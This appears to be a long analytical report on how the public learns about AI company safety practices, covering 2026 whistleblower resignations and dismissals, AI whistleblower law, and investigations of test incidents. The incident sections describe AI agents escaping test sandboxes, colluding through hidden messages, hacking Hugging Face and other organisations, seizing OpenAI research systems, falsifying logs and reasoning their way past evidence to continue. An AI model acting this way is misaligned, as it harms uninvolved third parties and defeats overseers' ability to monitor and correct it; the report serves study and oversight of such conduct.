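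A threat like this can work without anyone carrying it out. While the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was keeping quiet because of the threat.

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven signatories were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses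 on illegal activity, and few laws covered the risks that worried them.

Platformer complained that the signatories had called the company reckless without offering many details. The criticism is fair, but the signatories also said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking freely. Their letter would probably be vague whether they had evidence they could not share or had little evidence.

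Reporting a concern internally has risks too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he wrote a memo about protecting the company's models and methods from espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so.

### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

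Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies doing pretraining research, which makes models more capable. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's announcement of a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million.

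The posts and Coxon's later statements contain several kinds of claim, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately | Something he heard | Statements by the people concerned |
| Staff discuss the large risks about twice a week | An estimate from memory | Other employees' recollections |
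| Models know when someone is testing them | Something he met in daily work | Records of tests, which evaluators have also studied |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | An observation without figures | Review records, and someone who watches the reviewers |
| Pressure to race will make companies cut corners | A prediction | Repeated checks on the companies' conduct |
| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | A prediction | Nothing that could settle it in advance |

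Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He said the company was acting irresponsibly because he objected to its taking part in the race at all. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

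Several colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. At the council hearing a month later, the speaker asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst risk, but unlike Hubinger, none of them gave a figure.

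The colleagues' support is excellent evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day may share the same mistakes. Their support also doesn't confirm Coxon's later remark about unchecked code, which would be more useful to a regulator than a probability of extinction.

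Coxon's motives look better than those of most critics. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He kept his OpenAI equity but criticised OpenAI as well. Sceptics noted that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. The timing means he planned the announcement, which is common and has no bearing on whether it was true.

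Selection bias is a bigger problem. Suppose one employee in a thousand would publicly resign over safety each year, however well the company behaved. A company with 5,000 employees would then have about five such resignations a year. The public also hears much less from employees who have the same information and stay because they are satisfied. The number of resignations is therefore weak evidence of how well a company behaves, and readers learn more from specific claims that someone else can check.

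News coverage confused even simple facts about Coxon. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, which he was not. The headline Fortune ran on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) referred to "3 years of working at the lab", though he told Mills that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. His short stay matters more for judging what he said about Anthropic's practices than what he said about the industry.

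### The political effect

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The Republican leaders of Congress showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections.

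The companies reacted faster. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his call to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the next day he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Altman and Elon Musk also said development should slow. But Amodei proposed to keep training models, while Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving their capabilities.

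It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for a slower pace, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also reports that the attack contributed to Coxon's resignation. He probably hastened a debate that was already coming, and he certainly brought it to people who had never heard of the July letter.

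*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and in late September signed an agreement under which companies would take a series of voluntary steps. New York City went further by calling the October hearing, where it considered ten bills. Council speaker Julie Menin invited any current or former employee to come forward, publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Kokotajlo and Turner both testified under subpoena. Musk's company SpaceXAI also received a subpoena but sent nobody, and Menin planned to go to court.

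### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a four-page letter to the company's safety committees and advisers, disputing the allegations. Each also described on X what OpenAI had told them.

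| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The same investigation, and work on keeping advanced models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
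| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

Wang added that she had once opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak said that nobody had given him any details or put the reason in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

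OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called them a "significant breach of trust". It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations to admit outside safety auditors, ensure that models can be monitored, and let safety staff talk openly with outside researchers.

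OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. One possible explanation for the dismissals is that the researchers were behind a 1 September article in The Information, which they denied. The article reported that a secret technique used in Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was raising security concerns. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR, though Korbak says that contact was the only reason he heard. METR declined to comment.

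The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A company can have good reasons not to discuss former employees in detail, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, so its silence is only weak evidence against it. The researchers have lost their jobs and want to protect their reputations, and each can describe only their own conversations. But some of what they say should be easy to verify. Wang's request to remove her access and her message to the executive would have left dated records, which OpenAI presumably still has. An independent reader of the investigation file could also check whether the company had punished similar violations the same way when no outside evaluators were involved.

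The dispute affects outside evaluators whichever side is right. In the letter, the three wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator might ask an engineer whether a set of logs is complete. The logs might leave out one system, for a reason the engineer can't explain without describing something confidential. If the rules are unclear and colleagues have just lost their jobs, the engineer's safest response is to send the question to a lawyer. The evaluator then loses the quick, informal explanations that make working inside a company worthwhile, even if OpenAI never intended this.

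Written rules could help both sides by listing what staff may tell an evaluator, naming who decides doubtful cases and protecting anyone who follows the decision. They would also make a real violation easier to prove. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That did not happen, since METR was among the four organisations OpenAI named in November. The researchers also feared that outsiders would get narrower access, and that fear looks more justified after Apollo's complaint.

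### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most specific protection for people who work on frontier AI. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts that stop them from reporting one. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

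The protection has several conditions:

- **The employee:** the person's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **The recipient:** the report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.
- **The content:** the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

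The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control.

These conditions exclude much of what happened in 2026. Coxon did pretraining research and addressed the public, so he probably meets neither the employee condition nor the recipient condition. Korbak and Balesni probably had qualifying jobs, but METR is a private organisation and not a listed recipient. SB 53 would protect them for reporting a grave danger to the attorney general, but not for telling only METR. Journalists are not listed either. Other laws may cover some of these cases, but California's general whistleblower law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

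A practice can be lawful and dangerous without meeting the test for content. An employee who sees the kind of barely checked code that Coxon mentioned could not easily say that any one unread change poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, because the danger comes from thousands of changes over many months. The same is true of a testing period that shrinks by a few days with each new model. The employee has a stronger case if the company has promised careful review in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Employees therefore have more protection at companies that make more promises, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise less.

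Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore cover reports about some lawful conduct, and it does not have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill appears to have gone no further. In October 2026, Izaguirre described Congress as inactive on AI, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

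New York City is considering giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. Rewards could encourage reports from people who would otherwise stay silent to protect their careers. But someone who reports a lawful danger would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share.

### What interviews can establish

People without legal protection often talk to journalists, who can keep their names secret. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, and on internal messages and documents.

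Interviews are useful for establishing a sequence of events, such as who raised an objection, who heard it and what they did next. They can also reveal disagreements that don't appear in a company's publications. They are much less reliable for estimating how often something happens, because people remember the unusual cases, or for determining what a model can do, which requires testing. Memories also change, so an employee who recalls a safety argument after a public crisis may remember it as a clearer warning than it seemed at the time.

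A journalist has to find out how each source learned what they report. Three employees may describe the same meeting when none of them attended and all heard about it from one colleague, who may be wrong. Readers of an anonymous account usually cannot tell whether this has happened, so they depend on the reporter's care and on documents. The people who agree to talk are also not a representative sample. Those who left unhappy have more reason to speak than those who are content, and a current employee may talk to damage a rival inside the company. Interviewing many people reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the contented ones may all decline.

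Claims that outsiders can check get corrected sooner. In 2025 the blogger Andy Masley found that Hao's book overstated, by a factor of about a thousand, how much water a planned data centre in Chile would use compared with the local population. The cause was an error in units, which Hao corrected. Masley could find the mistake because water figures are public. An equally large mistake about a private conversation at OpenAI might never be corrected, since only the people present could spot it, and they may have reasons to stay quiet.

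Hao's experience also shows how a company can use access. In 2019, OpenAI let her spend three days at its office for a profile in MIT Technology Review. The article, published the next year, described a gap between the openness the company professed and the secrecy she found. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years and did not cooperate with her book. Shortly before the book came out, Altman publicly recommended two other books about the company, by writers he had talked to.

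A journalist who needs a company's cooperation is tempted to go easy on it, as is an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. A journalist who doesn't have that cooperation can write freely but hears less of the company's side, and may end up relying on its critics. The best accounts of an AI company are likely to come from comparing both kinds of reporting. If the two agree about an event, the desire to keep the company's favour probably did not determine what was reported.

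Reporting can also force a company to explain itself. OpenAI first gave its public reason for the October dismissals when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. But a leak can cause trouble for people who had nothing to do with it, as when the three researchers had to deny being the source of the Astra story.

### What daily presence can establish

An observer who is there every day can record things that people in interviews forget, choose not to tell or don't think worth mentioning. The classic example is *Laboratory Life* (1979), by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. From October 1975, Latour spent nearly two years as a part-time technician in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The laboratory studied hormones released by the brain, and Latour knew very little biology when he arrived.

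Latour and Woolgar ranked scientists' statements on a scale of five types, based on how they were worded. The lowest type is a guess, which people might make only in conversation. The second is a tentative claim, and the third is a claim that comes with a source or a qualification, such as "this group reported that the hormone has this structure". The fourth is a plain assertion that the hormone has the structure. The highest is knowledge so familiar that nobody states it. Much of the laboratory's work consisted of moving its own claims up this scale, by dropping the qualifications, and moving rivals' claims down.

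The same method could be useful inside an AI company. Suppose an engineer writes in a chat, "I think the monitor may be missing things in very long sessions." A week later, a draft report reads "the monitor has some limitations in long sessions", and the published version reads "automated monitoring covers internal use". Each sentence may be defensible, but the doubt has disappeared. Someone who followed the drafts and sat in the meetings could tell whether the engineers had resolved the doubt by testing the monitor or somebody had cut a sentence to meet a deadline. An interviewer arriving six months later might find that everyone remembered only the final wording.

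Long observation also makes it harder for staff to keep up an act. They can be careful for three days, but few could do so for two years while getting their work done. The observer sees ordinary days as well as crises, which reduces the selection bias that affects resignations and interviews. An observer whose career does not depend on the company also has less reason than an employee to defend it or take revenge.

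But an observer sees only one laboratory, and mostly the rooms and conversations its staff allow. Guillemin let Latour in, and Jonas Salk, who founded the institute, wrote the book's introduction. Two years among the same people can also turn an observer into a colleague who no longer notices what would surprise a stranger. The findings are hard to corroborate because nobody else was there taking notes. A second observer or a check against dated messages would strengthen them.

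An observer's technical ignorance matters more at an AI company than it did for Latour. He and Woolgar wanted to know how scientists come to accept a claim as fact, so they did not have to judge whether the experiments were sound. Many scientists reject their conclusion that laboratories "construct" facts, but readers who do can still use their record of what people did. An observer studying AI safety has to judge whether a monitor works, and so would need technical training or a partner who has it.

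The slow pace is also a problem. *Laboratory Life* came out about two years after Latour left the laboratory. At Anthropic in 2026, less than eight months passed between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, so a book on that schedule would describe models the company had long since replaced. It could still be valuable because a company's habits may last longer than its models. But someone who discovers that reviewers have stopped reading code cannot responsibly wait two years to publish it. Before the work begins, an observer would need an agreement about which findings to report at once and to whom.

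## Incident investigations and the powers of governments

Some problems inside AI companies become public because they have harmed someone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Outsiders had no general right to see the evidence, so almost everything the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies or from investigators they invited.

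### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was the largest. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, in computing environments it had tried to seal off from the internet and from each other. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents got around the barriers, began messaging each other, and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they obtained limited private data there and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

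The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up in their messages as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. They had also misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. Most of them already had an answer that the scoring program would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their results.

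| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and repairs the affected system |
| 8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents begin exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
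| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI staff noticed the first signs more than seven weeks before the alert that led to the discovery. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. An outsider with full access to the company's executives in June would have learned nothing about the problem, because the people who had seen it worked elsewhere in the company.

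### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, the models could reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

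Meta followed on 5 August with a much shorter account. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a sophisticated attack.

US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive two days later. She asked when Meta had first noticed the intrusion, whether anyone had been watching the test, whether the company had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done anything similar before. Meta's public statement had not answered these basic questions. She wanted a reply by 7 September, but a letter from one senator cannot compel a company to respond. She also conflated the three companies' incidents, describing the models as attacking without specific instructions. Anthropic had in fact told its models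 to break into a target, and they attacked the wrong one.

Holz's point that outsiders could not have discovered or reproduced these events is mostly right, but Hugging Face detected its intruder and shut it out six days before OpenAI's alert. Even so, it had no access to the OpenAI records that connected the attack to a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Even most of OpenAI's own staff cannot now reproduce the attack, because the company has encrypted the main model involved and closed it to researchers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders must rely on records.

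### How METR came to investigate

In late July, METR proposed that AI companies should log cases where their agents misbehave and submit the most serious to deeper, independent investigation, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR try this on the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

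METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the two sides agreed on:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal it?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also chose the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised messages in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

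OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It searched for signs of intrusion and gave the investigators the roughly 285 transcripts it found, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. That search was likely to miss agents that read the messages and declined to join in. METR pointed out that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. By the end, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, chosen mainly by a simpler rule that included any agent that had used the main message board.

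METR also tested whether the larger collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of that size can support such a conclusion. If the investigators had traced all 100 messages, they could have been 95% confident that missing agents wrote no more than about 3% of all messages, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

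### What METR could and could not establish

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined in anyway, although a few refused. Some also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but all those METR found were small trials.

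METR thought the test had contributed. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be beaten in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for ways to cheat. Companies can easily fix this flaw, though it doesn't excuse the agents, whose instructions clearly forbade other methods.

The investigators had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that these agents tended to accept the attackers' view of events and made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had misled it. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

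OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its drafting choices, but it stands by its findings.

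The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in the main week of the attack. It offers almost no evidence about how well OpenAI handled the incident, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which is the question that matters most for future models.

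For those subjects, readers have only OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that its usual monitors were not running on these tests, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but METR did not check the claim, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring during the investigation with the benefit of hindsight. After an air crash in the United States, a federal board decides what to examine and publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval. OpenAI, by contrast, set the boundaries of METR's inquiry and controlled the evidence, though it was generous within those boundaries.

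### Anthropic's second look

Preparing for an outside investigation helped Anthropic find a fourth incident before the investigation began. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company came across a set of test runs that its first search had missed, which included an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

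Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In its later assessment, it said it should not have based such strong claims on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and added clearer evidence that the target was real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the harm it might cause.

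In one simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led it to classify the situation as having no real stakes. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated a risk of misbehaviour this severe.

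Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its July statement, but anyone who relied on that statement would have had the wrong number of incidents and too mild an explanation of them. A company that reports within a week is likely to get things wrong, but waiting two months to investigate leaves the victims uninformed. A reporting rule could address both problems by requiring a quick notice first and a full account later.

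The terms for METR's investigation at Anthropic are better than those at OpenAI. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily.

### What the law requires companies to report

Three sets of rules already deal with a developer's internal use of its models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them as they stood in January 2026. The European rules are the AI Act and a code of practice that explains how signatories can comply.

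| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | A confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | The same | No fixed interval; companies reassess a model when its abilities change materially |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Companies must report them at any stage, even if they never release the model |
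| Immediate danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Covered by the duty to report serious incidents |
| Detailed test results | Not required | Not required | Required when a company puts a model on the market |
| Finding the companies covered | No register | Developers register and renew every two years | Regulators can request documents, but must know what to ask for |

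California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical in most respects. Both require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not.

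A reporting deadline by itself would have done little to shorten the delays in the 2026 incidents. Most of the delay came before anyone in charge knew there was something to report, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to discover the incident sooner. OpenAI announced its role two days after the alert, and Anthropic published its first three cases six days after identifying them. Judged by those announcements, OpenAI would have met the limits in both California and New York, while Anthropic would have met only California's. This assumes that the incidents count as "critical safety incidents", which is far from certain when nobody was hurt.

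Quarterly summaries would not have helped much either. A summary for April to June would have covered the weeks when OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages and reached the internet. The leaders responsible for security had not understood what was happening, so even an honest summary could easily have left it out.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that recur across these rules and a proposed federal law. They attribute these weaknesses to an assumption borrowed from product regulation, that a company develops something before selling it and the danger begins with the sale.

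Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. A developer can therefore treat a model as an experiment long after its staff have come to depend on it. The proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the bill's ban on deploying models that don't comply would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

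The AI Kill Switch Act, a newer federal bill, has a similar problem. Two members of Congress introduced it on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as a reason. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report events such as a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during a structured test, so OpenAI would not have had to report it under the bill. The bill's text dates from 13 July, before anyone had connected OpenAI with the intrusion.

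**Fixed checks on changing models.** A company may adjust an internal model every day, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Under all three sets of rules, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to require a new assessment or disclosure. Suppose a developer makes 40 changes in a quarter, each of which improves a model's performance on some dangerous task by 2%. Nobody would call any single change material, but the total is

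1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2

so the model performs more than twice as well as the version the company assessed. A rule could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one assessed, and not with the version from the day before.

A regulator can't request documents on a model it doesn't know about, and an internal model produces no customer complaints, press reviews or sales to alert it. New York's register helps officials identify the companies, but not what those companies are running. The quarterly reports are summaries, and neither state law provides an independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

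The lack of information looks like the most serious of the three. Legislators can amend the law to define a word such as "extensively" or change a reporting interval. But however they amended the reporting rules, California would not have learned about messages that OpenAI's own leadership had overlooked. Either the regulator would have needed its own people close enough to the work to hear about them, or the company would have had to search its records more thoroughly.

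### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The attack on Hugging Face took place a few weeks before the new powers took effect, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

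Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Kwon and Casper discuss two relevant provisions. One exempts AI systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. They think it covers systems such as models built to study safety, but shouldn't cover a system that speeds up commercial development. The other excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. On their reading, a company that uses a model in its own internal work has put it into service, so the exclusion no longer applies.

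That reading is persuasive for a model that writes a company's code every day, but the 2026 cases are less clear. OpenAI was testing its research model and did not intend to release it, which sounds very much like testing before a system goes into service. But about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The research model could also have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. METR's terms did not let it investigate that, but a Commission inquiry could. The code of practice also requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which suggests that its drafters did not see testing as wholly private.

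There are good reasons for a research exemption, since companies might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities if those tests were legally risky. But the exemption would be too broad if it also covered attacks on people who have nothing to do with the research. The Commission could let companies choose what to test and still hold them responsible for containing the tests.

### Testing by governments

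Governments can also examine models directly. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials wanted to understand the security implications before the models reached the market. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, including the tests for cheating in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked ordinary. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of real threats, and they don't depend on AI companies for their income.

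In August, the White House went over a framework for these evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but the public can't tell what a pass means without knowing which dangers the government looks for.

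An agreement to test products before they go on sale would also have given officials no reason to see the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

Government testers can have accidents too. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike the testers in Anthropic's own incidents. The Institute deserves credit for disclosing what happened, but the incident weakens any argument that dangerous tests become safe once a public body runs them.

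The US government has sometimes used much stronger powers. In June, according to Fortune, it effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again. So officials can act quickly without a law written for AI. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to finding out whether a company supervises the models it uses internally.

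### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They add that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems far more capable than people.

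The companies committed to set up internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have their boards oversee the results. Large companies check their accounts in a similar way. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as a continuation of self-regulation. In practice, "morally binding" means that the companies face no legal penalty for breaking a commitment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

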